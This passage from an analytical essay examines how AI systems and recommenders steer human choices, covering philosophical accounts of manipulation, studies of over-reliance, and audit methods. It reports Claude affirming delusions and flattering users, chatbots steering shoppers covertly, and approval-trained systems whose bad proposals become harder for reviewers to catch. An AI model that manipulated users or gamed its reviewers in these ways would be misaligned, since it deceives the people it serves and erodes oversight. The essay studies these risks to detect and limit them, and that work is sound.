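The argument for unprompted steering is weakest in its field evidence, which is limited and mixed on whether deployed recommenders shift preferences. The conditions for such steering exist. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook and other large platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning in their recommenders. They base their simulated readers on experiments by Bail and colleagues (2018), who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. But those experiments tested the effect of the content and don't show that a recommender has learned to choose content for that effect.

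*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) comes closer, with a large randomised experiment on a live platform. A temporary campaign meant to serve a social good made people use the platform more, even after the campaign ended. The study attributes much of this effect to the recommender, which learned from what people did during the campaign and changed the mix of content it showed them. A temporary campaign can therefore have lasting effects on behaviour through a recommender that nobody told to preserve them.

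The experiment doesn't show whether people's tastes changed. The campaign may have revealed interests they already had, and the study suggests using such campaigns to discover "latent preferences". The same doubt applies to the news example. If the reader's clicks on B rise from 40 to 90 per cent, she may have acquired a new taste, or the site may have learned which articles on B she liked all along. The click records could look the same in both cases, even though the site changed what she wants only in the first.

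Some shifts may also be small or brief. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites surveys in which users say they choose content strategically, and psychological models in which opinions drift back to a baseline after a temporary change. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows mathematically and in simulations that people can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions by cutting back on recommended content. This protects only people who notice the influence and care enough to act, and neither paper measures how many do.

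Even a temporary shift can increase total clicks. The news site gives up two expected clicks to raise the reader's interest in B and then gains 0.3 per round, so it gains clicks overall if her new interest lasts at least seven rounds. Whether a real platform has this incentive depends on how much people change, how long the change lasts and how many leave in the meantime, all of which probably differ between platforms.

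Clicks on the platform can't supply all of these numbers, because they depend on both people's tastes and what the platform showed them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests inferring hidden preferences from the choices people make in a fixed situation. An experiment could randomly assign people to a recommender that plans for long-term engagement or to one that doesn't, and later offer both groups the same options. A difference between the groups' choices would be evidence that the planning had changed what people wanted, and a follow-up months later could show whether the change had lasted.

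## When is steering manipulation, and when is it help?

Evidence that a machine has changed someone's choice doesn't settle whether the change was wrong. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. They disagree about which of the many influences in between count as manipulation, and about what makes it wrong. Four cases of steering bring out the disagreements:

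- An algorithm shows a loan manager a repayment chance of 0.94 instead of 0.8, to offset his habit of giving high probabilities too little weight.
- A smart watch prompts a patient with dementia to wash his hands.
- A shop's chatbot, under an instruction to persuade, guides a shopper to a sponsored book.
- A controller gives two squares equal numbers of rewards, but times them so that a player picks one square more often.

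### Nudges and hypernudges

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the "nudge" in 2008 as a way to help people choose better. They define a nudge, in a passage Yeung quotes in *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), as any feature of a choice's setting that predictably changes what people do without forbidding an option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake is nudging customers, who can still take the cake. Thaler and Sunstein defend such arrangements as "libertarian paternalism", which means influencing people for their own good while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

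The watch's prompts fit this definition well. The chatbot's sales talk also fits, since the shopper can still pick any book, but the shop chose the target for its own benefit. The player's case may fall outside the definition because rewards are economic incentives, although a one-cent reward is hardly significant. The loan algorithm meets every part of the definition, since it forbids nothing and doesn't change the manager's pay, yet it misreports a probability. The definition requires that people keep their options but not that they receive the truth, so a lie can count as a nudge.

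Yeung, a legal scholar, argues that software has made nudging far more potent. A speed hump slows every vehicle alike, including ambulances. Google Maps lets drivers ignore its directions, but when they do, it works out a new route from wherever the car is. Yeung calls this a "hypernudge", a nudge that software personalises and keeps revising, using the person's own responses and patterns across all users.

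A hypernudge is a closed loop, unlike an ordinary nudge, which is an open one. The watch and the chatbot both qualify, and so would the loan algorithm if it kept re-estimating the manager's habits. The term describes a mechanism, which people may welcome as they would directions to the airport. Yeung objects to its use on three grounds: operators may have illegitimate motives, may exploit weaknesses in people's thinking to bypass their reasoning, and may keep the workings secret. The chatbot is open to all three objections, but none clearly applies to a watch that tells a patient in plain words to use the soap.

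### Hidden influence and induced mistakes

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised 2026) quotes them as saying that the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Roessler and Susser add that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people decide.

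On this account, the loan algorithm manipulates the manager even if every decision improves, because he doesn't know that it has altered the number. The player doesn't know that a controller is timing his rewards. Most shoppers who used the persuasive chatbot also failed to notice any bias. The patient can hear the watch's prompts, but he may not realise that software selects them for their effect on him. Whether this influence counts as hidden depends on whether a person has to know that it exists, what it is for, or how it works.

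Critics of defining manipulation as covert influence point out that guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulative. A defender can reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip can weigh it like any other consideration, and so still makes the decision herself. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, side with the critics. They accept that more covertness will on average mean more manipulation, but treat it as a useful sign of manipulation rather than its definition.

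Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something less relevant, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. His 2025 "Mistake Account" extends the idea to pressure. Nagging counts as manipulation when it leads people to act against their own better judgement, because that is also a mistake.

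The standards for what counts as faulty can be the influencer's own or objective. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) classes Noggle's account as centred on the influencer, and the 1996 version of that account uses the influencer's own view of what is faulty. On that version, a salesman who sincerely believes that a bad product is excellent doesn't manipulate anyone by praising it, though he might on an objective standard.

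On Noggle's account, prompting the patient to wash dirty hands is clearly help, because it draws attention to something that matters. The account also explains how the chatbot can manipulate with true statements. If the chatbot dwells on the small flaws of other books, the shopper gives those flaws too much attention. The player sees only real rewards, but he makes a mistake if he concludes that the target square holds more of them.

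The loan case is harder because the algorithm makes the manager believe a false number so that he acts as he would if he had weighed the true one properly. Under the hidden-influence account, this is wrong because it interferes with his control over his decision. Under an account based on mistakes, the answer depends on whether what counts is the mistaken belief or the mistaken decision it prevents.

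### Four criteria

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, set out four criteria that a definition might use, without settling on one definition:

- Incentive: influencing the person would improve the system's score in training.
- Intent: an observer can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- Covertness: the person is to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
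- Harm: on one proposal, the person is worse off overall than if the system had not acted.

A definition that required all four of these criteria might not count the chatbot as manipulative, even though it strongly affected what shoppers chose. The chatbot's developers didn't train it to sell the sponsored books, so the incentive is the shop's and not the system's. Harm is also uncertain, because the sponsored books suited shoppers no worse than the others on average.

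Harm is disputed in the loan case too. The bank gains, the applicant gets a fairer hearing and the manager decides better by the bank's standards. But Xu and Dean warn of "accountability laundering", in which people are held responsible for decisions that a hidden design caused. The manager could suffer that harm even if all his decisions were good.

| Case | Nudge or hypernudge? | Hidden influence? | Induced mistake? | Incentive, intent, covertness and harm |
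|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan manager | A nudge, and a hypernudge if it keeps updating | Yes | Yes in his belief, no in his decision | All present except harm, which is disputed |
| Patient | A hypernudge | Not if he understands the prompts | No, if the prompts are accurate | Incentive and intent, with little covertness and no obvious harm |
| Shopper | A hypernudge, but for the shop's benefit | Yes, though less clearly with labels | Yes, if the chatbot distorts the comparison | Covert, with the rest uncertain |
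| Player | Neither, if the rewards count as significant | Yes | Yes, if he thinks the square holds more rewards | All present, but the harm is a few cents at most |

Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will fit every case. Anne Barnhill suggests that for practical purposes it is more useful to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. That feature is a false number in the loan manager's case and a one-sided comparison from an apparent helper in the shopper's.

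### Is influence unavoidable?

Defenders of nudges often reply that nobody can present a choice neutrally. A surgeon explaining the risk of an operation can give its survival rate or its death rate, and if she gives both, one has to come first. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when told that 10 per cent die. If she must push patients one way or the other, the argument goes, she may as well push them towards the better choice.

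Some influence on other people is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify using it deliberately for one's own purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but a job applicant still isn't entitled to bump a rival out of the door to make him late for his interview.

The argument also covers less than it seems to. It is most convincing when every available presentation is honest and each one favours something, as with the surgeon's two rates. The other examples also require some choice of number, timing or order, but the loan screen could show 0.8, the rewards could come at random, and the shop doesn't have to tell a chatbot to sell some of its books.

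An adaptive, personalised controller differs even more from a fixed presentation. A customer who notices the fruit at eye level can reach past it every day, and the shelf stays as it is. A controller can record that she reached past it and try something else, so her resistance helps it choose the next signal. When everyone sees a different arrangement, people also can't easily compare what they were shown. Yeung points out that one hypernudge on Facebook can affect millions of users at once, whereas a speed hump affects only a vehicle or two at a time.

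Adaptation can also make steering less intrusive. A watch that stays silent while the patient is already washing interferes less than one that repeats every instruction. Yeung also doesn't measure the power she attributes to hypernudges. In the competition with the two squares, the adaptive schedule RaCaS did only about six percentage points better than its designers' best fixed schedule. Adaptation alone is therefore not enough to condemn the influence, but it is a reason to look harder at who chose the target.

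### Good outcomes and autonomy

Few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, so showing that steering leaves people better off is not a complete defence of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He may have done the right thing overall, but helping her honestly would have been better. Philosophers call such manipulation "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that the manipulation counts against the act even when other considerations outweigh it.

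The same reasoning applies to the loan manager. The bank could show him the true figure of 0.8 and explain that people tend to give high probabilities too little weight. If that worked, the better decisions would no longer justify the false number.

The objection from autonomy is that people have a claim to run their own lives, even if somebody else could run them better. Roessler and Susser think the threat to autonomy is a deeper harm of online manipulation than any economic loss. The philosopher Sarah Buss is less worried. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much manipulation is benign, as in courtship. Massimo Renzo thinks it is part of the problem that they still choose, because the manipulator imposes an end and uses their own reasoning to reach it. He thinks this applies even when the manipulation is for the person's own good.

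If the problem with steering is that it imposes ends on people, it matters who sets the target. Xu and Dean call the loan manager too cautious because his decisions keep the bank from maximising its profit. The bank may be entitled to set lending policy, but it could do that with an open instruction. The shop sets the chatbot's target, and the legal scholar Ryan Calo calls this kind of marketing "nudging for profit". The patient's target might be set by a carer or by the patient himself. If he asked for the watch while he could still judge the matter, there is a strong case for calling the steering help.

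Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people directly what influence they want, for instance how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. One could also ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed, but this is weaker evidence because the steering may have produced their approval. A platform that profits from long visits may have little interest in the answers.

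### Does consent in advance suffice?

Carroll and colleagues regard influence as persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it. Some steering may stop working under those conditions. Yeung imagines a cafeteria that displays healthier food more prominently, with a sign at the entrance explaining that the staff do this because many customers want to eat well but find it hard. She expects this openness to weaken the nudge, and quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that such techniques "work best in the dark".

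This is an argument rather than an empirical finding, and the bookshop experiment gives it little support, since warnings and labels made no significant difference to shoppers' choices. But an effect that persists after disclosure isn't automatically acceptable. The shoppers may have been content with the influence, or the labels may not have told them what they needed to know to resist it.

People might instead agree in advance to hidden influence without learning when it will happen. Yeung illustrates this "second-order consent" with two imaginary notices from Facebook. In the first, Facebook states that an algorithm selects posts to foster the company's commercial success. She considers this inadequate to authorise a news feed that secretly favours certain politicians. In the second, Facebook states that the feed encourages users to favour the candidates it prefers. Users who dislike this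 can leave, and those who stay might count as having waived their right not to be deceived. Valid consent of this kind would have to specify the type of deception and its aim, though not each instance.

The player could give such consent if the researchers told him that they might influence his choices and would explain how afterwards. The loan manager could agree to let the bank offset his bias, but if he knew the size of the correction, he could undo it, so the arrangement would work only while he shared the bank's aim. The patient might agree to the watch early in his illness and push it away later, and his earlier consent doesn't settle which wish should prevail.

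For consumer services, consent is often a formality. Yeung cites an estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year to read the online privacy policies they accept. Companies also ask for consent to uses of data that they haven't yet thought of. Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to study whether emotions spread between them, and claimed that the users had consented by accepting its terms of service. Yeung argues that users could not reasonably have expected such an experiment, and that Facebook probably hadn't thought of it when it wrote the terms. She also argues that even valid consent to share data doesn't extend to being deceived.

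### Can an optimising system intend to manipulate?

Many definitions of manipulation require an intent to influence the target. That condition is hard to apply to a program that tests versions of a website and keeps whichever brings the most purchases. The program may keep features that would count as manipulation if a designer had chosen them for their effect.

Carroll and colleagues review attempts to define intent without assuming a mind. Under Henry Ashton's basic definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The hand-washing controller of Snow and colleagues fits this definition fairly well, because it calculates the expected effect of each signal before sending one. A Q-learning recommender stores only estimates of how much reward each signal will bring. It might send the same signals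 without explicitly predicting what the reader will do, so it is unclear whether it foresees anything. Any predictions a language model makes are also hard to find inside its network.

Researchers could test a system's behaviour without examining its internals. Kenton and colleagues define an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Researchers could therefore change how a simulated person responds to the system's signals and see whether the system adjusts them to keep its influence. If it does, its behaviour looks more like planning than accident.

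Another approach is to look for intent outside the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists the intentions of the designers, the product or the user, and adds foreseeable harm, as in negligence law. In the bookshop example, the intent can be traced to whoever instructed the chatbot. But when a recommender learns by itself that polarising its readers brings more clicks, foreseeable harm may be the only basis left for calling its steering manipulation.

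Definitions of manipulation that don't require intent cover systems that nobody meant to be manipulative, and they don't require investigators to prove a network's aim. But they can't distinguish a pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that tries an action at random and happens to influence someone covertly and harmfully, in a way that also raises its score. They think "manipulation" seems too strong a word if the system doesn't do this consistently. Franklin and colleagues include intent in their framework for the same reason. However, a definition that required intent but not harm would count a program as manipulative for ordering mathematics exercises to help pupils learn.

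Marcia Baron and Michael Klenk propose weaker requirements for the manipulator's state of mind. Baron requires only that the manipulator aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means. Klenk's manipulator disregards whether the influence shows the person reasons to do what the manipulator wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that technology could manipulate in Klenk's sense, or that designers could be at fault for taking too little care.

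By that standard, even the watch could manipulate the patient. If its controller may send any sound or message that leads to hand-washing, it will select a frightening one whenever fear works better than a plain instruction. Its designers could instead limit it to messages that tell him what to do and why, so that whichever one it selects as most effective also gives him a reason.

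## What happens to human agency and oversight?

A patient who hears why he should use the soap can still consider whether to use it. If he only ever follows instructions, he may lose something, even though nobody has deceived him and the soap has cleaned his hands.

A loan officer who works with an algorithm for years could lose agency in three ways. He may make fewer decisions himself, because he accepts recommendations without reading the applications. He may reason less well when he has to judge an application alone. He may also come to hold beliefs and values that are less his own, for instance if he starts to see borrowers only through the measures on his screen. These losses can occur separately. An officer who leaves routine cases to the algorithm and spends the time on hard ones makes fewer decisions but may reason better. All three losses weaken oversight, because a bank that relies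 on him to catch the algorithm's mistakes needs him to read the applications, reason well about them and apply his own standards.

### "Look here" and "do this"

An attention signal marks a decision as important, while an action signal recommends what to do. *Action vs. attention signals for human-ai collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2025), cited in RealKM's *What form should AI-driven advice take?* (2026), compares the two. It uses chess because computers give extremely accurate advice there and researchers can measure the quality of every move.

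INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, the researchers' own summary, describes how about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games under three conditions. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged such moments without suggesting a move. In the rest, it gave no help.

Action signals, which revealed a move, improved the immediate move most, but on the moves that followed players made more mistakes, took longer to decide and struggled to regain their rhythm. Attention signals, which told players only where to look, improved the immediate move less but also improved the moves after it. Both kinds of signal led to better play than no help, even counting the mistakes that followed action signals. Attention signals alone gave expert players over 70 per cent of the benefit of action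 signals, but they helped weaker players less.

The researchers call the decline the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to reduced effort and interrupted thinking. One player admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." But a strong move can also lead to a position the player doesn't know how to handle. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that the best move depends on the best follow-up, which a person may fail to find, like the doctor who starts the new treatment and then takes the wrong next step. This would hurt even a player who had thought as hard as usual, so the decline isn't necessarily a sign of lost judgement.

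The researchers expect a similar problem at work, where a loan officer used to following recommendations may be unprepared for an unusual application that the model can't handle. They still favour action signals when there is no time to think, such as when a pilot has to avoid a collision.

### Help at the press of a button

The decline within a game lasts for a few moves. A 12-week experiment, which Knowledge at Wharton describes in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, tested how AI help affects skill over a longer period. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports 216 participants. All belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger.

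All the players trained with the same app, which matched its play to their level. It alerted them to positions where there was a best move to find, then told them whether they had found it. The researchers also gave a randomly chosen group a button that revealed the best move before they moved. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's website, players without the button improved by 64 per cent and players with it by 30 per cent.

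The harm came mostly when players asked for help with positions that were difficult but that they could have worked out themselves. Players with the button also completed fewer training games, so less practice may explain some of the gap. INSEAD Knowledge reports that players knew they were relying on the AI too much but still used it more and more, which suggests that a warning about over-reliance may not be enough.

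Both groups improved, so the button slowed learning without making anyone a worse player. This is weaker evidence that an experienced officer would lose a skill he already has. The comparison also can't show whether the alerts were better than no AI, since both groups received them.

People can lose a skill without losing agency. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with satellite navigation. But overseeing a machine requires the skill to notice its mistakes, and if the machine replaces that skill, it also takes over the job of checking itself.

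### Handing over judgement

Unlike the chess players, someone deciding whether to leave a partner has no agreed standard to measure the choice against, and can lose touch with their own beliefs and values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto.

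Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. In one example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead them about which species live there, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the forest, or draft a public comment that doesn't express what they think.

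Transcripts rarely reveal what a person truly values or does after the conversation. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these outcomes. They analysed a week of conversations from December 2025 in four steps:

1. A small model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims.
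2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion.
3. For moderate and severe cases, the larger model also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as an expression of regret.
4. Software grouped descriptions of similar conversations, so the researchers could study patterns without reading individual chats.

Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the research.

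| Kind of distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What "severe" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The AI confirms delusions or invents information |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

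In severe cases of reality distortion, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy or had a divine identity. In value judgement cases, it labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what they deserved. In action cases, it wrote romantic messages for people who sent them almost unchanged and came back for more. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (9.5 per cent in Anthropic's summary), but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software development.

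Signs of actual harm were rarer. About 1 in 2,100 conversations showed a user adopting a distorted belief, and about 1 in 5,600 showed a user acting in a way that seemed to conflict with their values. Some people who sent messages drafted by the AI later wrote that "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably a lower bound, because people may never realise what has happened or may not return to report it.

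Errors by the rating model could also inflate the rates. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, being one level off can mean confusing "moderate" with "severe". Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated just 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for reality distortion, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the severe cases. The study is therefore better evidence that these patterns exist, and of where they are most common, than of their exact frequency.

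Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those topics. New Claude models came out at about the same time, but the increase took months. The kinds of people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic errors, fewer users may complain about them, which would make disempowering conversations a larger share of those rated.

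Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This is unsurprising if they wanted agreement or a finished message and got it. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. They stayed above average when the person had adopted a false belief, probably because someone who still holds the belief thinks the AI was right. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the same users would have preferred a reply that left more of the judgement to them, and they acknowledge that some people may want to defer.

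None of this required a controller with a target action. Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts, and that Claude went along instead of pushing them in a particular direction. But such users would be easy to steer, because someone who asks a machine what to do and sends whatever it writes lets whoever controls the machine choose the target action.

### Too little reliance and too much

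There is also plenty of evidence that people ignore advice, including the 2019 laboratory study and the review of AI in the courts mentioned earlier. People resist advice from humans as well as machines. In *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, chess players ignored too much of the good advice they received from experts. Weaker players lost more by sticking to their first idea, so the people who most needed help benefited less than they could have.

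Newer studies find over-reliance as well, sometimes within the same group. In the 2026 sepsis study, most clinicians who received poor suggestions ignored them, but the suggestions still led some to choose plans that few would have chosen unaided. The analysts who worked with an opinionated agent usually followed it.

*Does AI Crowd Out Context?* describes a less obvious kind of over-reliance. Radiologists in the experiment assessed chest X-rays with or without AI predictions and the patient's clinical history, which the algorithm lacked. Without AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable, but with AI this relationship reversed. The finding challenges an assumption often made in hospitals, that an algorithm will supply precision while the doctor supplies knowledge of the patient. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025)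 likewise reports disappointing results from giving AI to radiologists and fact-checkers.

How often people follow advice is a poor measure of how well they use it. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A reviewer who accepts exactly those 80 answers and reverses the other 20 gets all 100 right. A second reviewer accepts 80 answers at random and reverses the rest. She can expect to keep 64 of the correct answers and fix 4 of the wrong ones, which gives her 68. Both reviewers follow the AI 80 per cent of the time, but the second would have got 80 right by accepting every answer.

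*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows in theory that advice can also lower the quality of decisions by making investigation less worthwhile. As a simple illustration, suppose an applicant is equally likely to repay or default, and the loan officer values a correct decision at 1 and a wrong one at 0. He can learn the truth by investigating, but the effort subtracts 0.3 from the value he gets. Without advice, he investigates, because 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 is better than the 0.5 he can expect from guessing, and he is always right. If he can instead follow an algorithm that is right 80 per cent of the time, he can expect 0.8 with no effort, so he stops investigating and is wrong one time in five. He is better off, but the bank gets worse decisions.

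The result depends on how investigation works. In an earlier model by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, with two possible states, two actions and a standard measure of the effort needed to gather information, machine predictions never lower the quality of decisions. There, a person can gain certainty a little at a time and stops at a fixed level, so advice saves effort without leaving them less sure. *Does AI Help or Harm?* shows that this finding doesn't hold for decision problems in general.

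### When the machine seeks approval

To guard against machine error, institutions often require a person to approve each action a system proposes. Approval is evidence that a proposal is good because good proposals are more likely to be approved than bad ones. If developers train the system to obtain approval, that difference can shrink.

Suppose 10 per cent of a system's proposals are bad, and a reviewer approves 95 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. The chance that an approved proposal is bad is

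(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 2.3 per cent

Now suppose that training for approval makes bad proposals more convincing without improving any proposals, so that the reviewer approves 80 per cent of the bad ones. The chance that an approved proposal is bad rises to 8.6 per cent, barely below the 10 per cent it would be without review. The overall approval rate also rises, from 87.5 to 93.5 per cent, so anyone who judges the system by that rate will think it has improved.

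A system can mislead its reviewer without any intent to deceive. Training for approval removes the faults that a reviewer notices, so the ones that remain are those he is least able to catch. A second reviewer adds little if she misses the same faults. The problem gets worse if the reviewer has lost the skill to judge the proposal himself, or learns about the case only through the system trained to get his approval.

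Training for approval can also improve proposals. If a reviewer can easily check whether a proposal works, the simplest way to win approval may be to make it work. The evidence from Claude is mixed on this point. Besides studying users' ratings, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program used in training that scores replies by how much people are expected to like them. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring ones. This did not noticeably change the share of disempowering replies. The preference model therefore favoured such replies less than raw user ratings would suggest, but selecting by its scores didn't reliably reduce them.

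### Who is responsible for a steered decision?

People usually deserve blame for a decision only if they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and could have done otherwise. Steering can split these conditions between different parties. The loan manager could have refused to follow the algorithm, but he didn't know that it had altered the score. The bank did know, and it left the formal decision to him. He can reasonably be held responsible for ignoring facts in front of him, but the bank should answer for the effect of the altered number. Blaming only the manager would be the "accountability laundering" that Xu and Dean warn about.

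Responsibility is harder to assign when people ask to be led. A user who asks for a breakup message and sends it has made a choice, and Anthropic places some of the responsibility on users by emphasizing their active part in these exchanges. But Anthropic can see patterns across millions of conversations that no single user can, and it can change the product for everyone. It accepts that safeguards aimed at individual exchanges may miss problems that build up over time, though it also considers user education necessary. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and it would be unfair to expect the same caution from those users as from someone who wants help with a cover letter.

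If a recommender learns to change people's tastes without being told to, nobody chose that goal, but its developers still chose the reward and decided whether to measure the effects. Ignorance of those effects is a weaker excuse once the risk is known and the developers can check for it.

Human reviewers need enough time and information to be responsible for what they approve. Someone who has to review 200 proposals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and the institution that sets this pace shares the blame for bad approvals. The threat of blame can also distort decisions. RealKM describes a 2024 study by Almog and colleagues of tennis officials after the introduction of Hawk-Eye, an electronic system that can expose wrong calls. The officials' accuracy generally improved, but they let more borderline shots pass for fear of public embarrassment. A reviewer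 who has to justify every rejection, but not the mistakes he approves on a machine's advice, has a similar reason to approve.

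## How can steering be detected and limited?

A machine can often steer people without making a bad proposal, through what it selects and when it sends it. A reviewer who checks proposals one at a time can reject a bad one but may miss this kind of steering. An auditor therefore has to study people's decisions as well as the machine's output.

### Why accuracy checks miss steering

An accuracy check gives the same score to two shopping assistants that each answer 95 out of 100 questions correctly, even if one makes its five mistakes at random and the other makes all five on the most expensive purchases, always in the seller's favour.

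The timing of a mistake can also affect how much damage it does. In *Position*, an analysis of attacks on people who work with AI, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue that users check less carefully after a run of accurate predictions, so they can miss a serious error. In their simulations, a few well-timed errors could influence decisions more than frequent ones did.

Some steering involves no errors. The assistant that left out aeroplane noise made only true statements, and the controller in the two-square task gave each square the required 25 rewards.

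### Withholding signals at random

An operator can measure a signal's effect by withholding it from people chosen at random. Suppose a shop switches its assistant off for 1,000 shoppers and leaves it on for another 1,000, and 46 per cent of shoppers with the assistant buy the more expensive headphones, compared with 30 per cent of those without it. Because the shoppers were assigned at random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so the assistant raised the share by about 16 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 20).

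This doesn't yet show that the assistant favours the shop's interests, because the more expensive pair might suit more people. To find out, the shop can also change the assistant's records for a random half of the shoppers so that the cheaper pair appears to be more profitable. If only 31 per cent of them buy the more expensive pair, 15 of the 16 points depend on the shop's profit and not on the shoppers' needs. Salvi and colleagues similarly varied the commercial aim by marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

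Steering aimed at a few people is harder to find. If the assistant sways half of a susceptible 2 per cent of shoppers and nobody else, the overall share moves by one percentage point. An experiment would need about 33,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. An auditor who could guess which shoppers were susceptible, and tested only them, would need a few dozen.

To detect lasting effects, an auditor would have to assign readers to different recommenders from the start. On the news site that built up a reader's interest in topic B, an auditor who only varied single articles after round ten would find that the reader clicks on B 90 per cent of the time and on A 60 per cent. The site would seem to be giving her what she likes, and the auditor would miss the change in her interests.

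Outsiders usually can't run such experiments. Carroll and colleagues note that almost all popular platforms keep their recommender systems secret, out of concern that people would game them. Researchers without access have to rely on records. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, a 2023 audit of Amazon's book recommendations, measures "Barrier-to-Exit", an estimate of how much effort users must make to show that their preferences in a category have changed. A rising barrier would fit the theory that companies profit from making customers predictable, but it could also rise because different people started rating books. Without random assignment, it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Even proof that preferences shifted wouldn't settle whether the shift was harmful, which Carroll and colleagues regard as a question of values.

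### An audit based on behavioural records

George and colleagues propose an audit that needs only a record of people's choices and rewards. It has four steps:

1. Fit a recurrent network with four units to the records.
2. Use the network to predict what happens if a person keeps picking one option and never gets a reward. The person's tendency to pick that option moves until it settles at a value called a fixed point.
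3. Compare each person's fixed point with those of people whom nobody steered.
4. Flag anyone who has drifted outside the normal range.

Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024) had already applied this kind of analysis to human choices in *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*. George and colleagues use it to compare ordinary reward schedules with a controller's. In a task with two options, the no-reward fixed point moved from −0.24 to +1.11 (p < 0.001). If these figures are log-odds of picking the same option again, they correspond to probabilities of 44 and 75 per cent, so steered people would keep returning to an option that gives no reward. In a task where people had to press a key or hold back, the fixed point for holding back moved from −2.81 to +1.32 (p = 0.013).

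George and colleagues conclude that the controller changes how people decide, instead of pushing them trial by trial. But the reward schedule alone could explain the result. If a controller only occasionally rewards players who have settled on the target, the data will include many cases where a player picks the target, gets no reward, and picks it again. A small network fitted to those data could show a shifted fixed point even if the player's way of learning had not changed. Auditors could still use the shift as evidence of the reward schedule.

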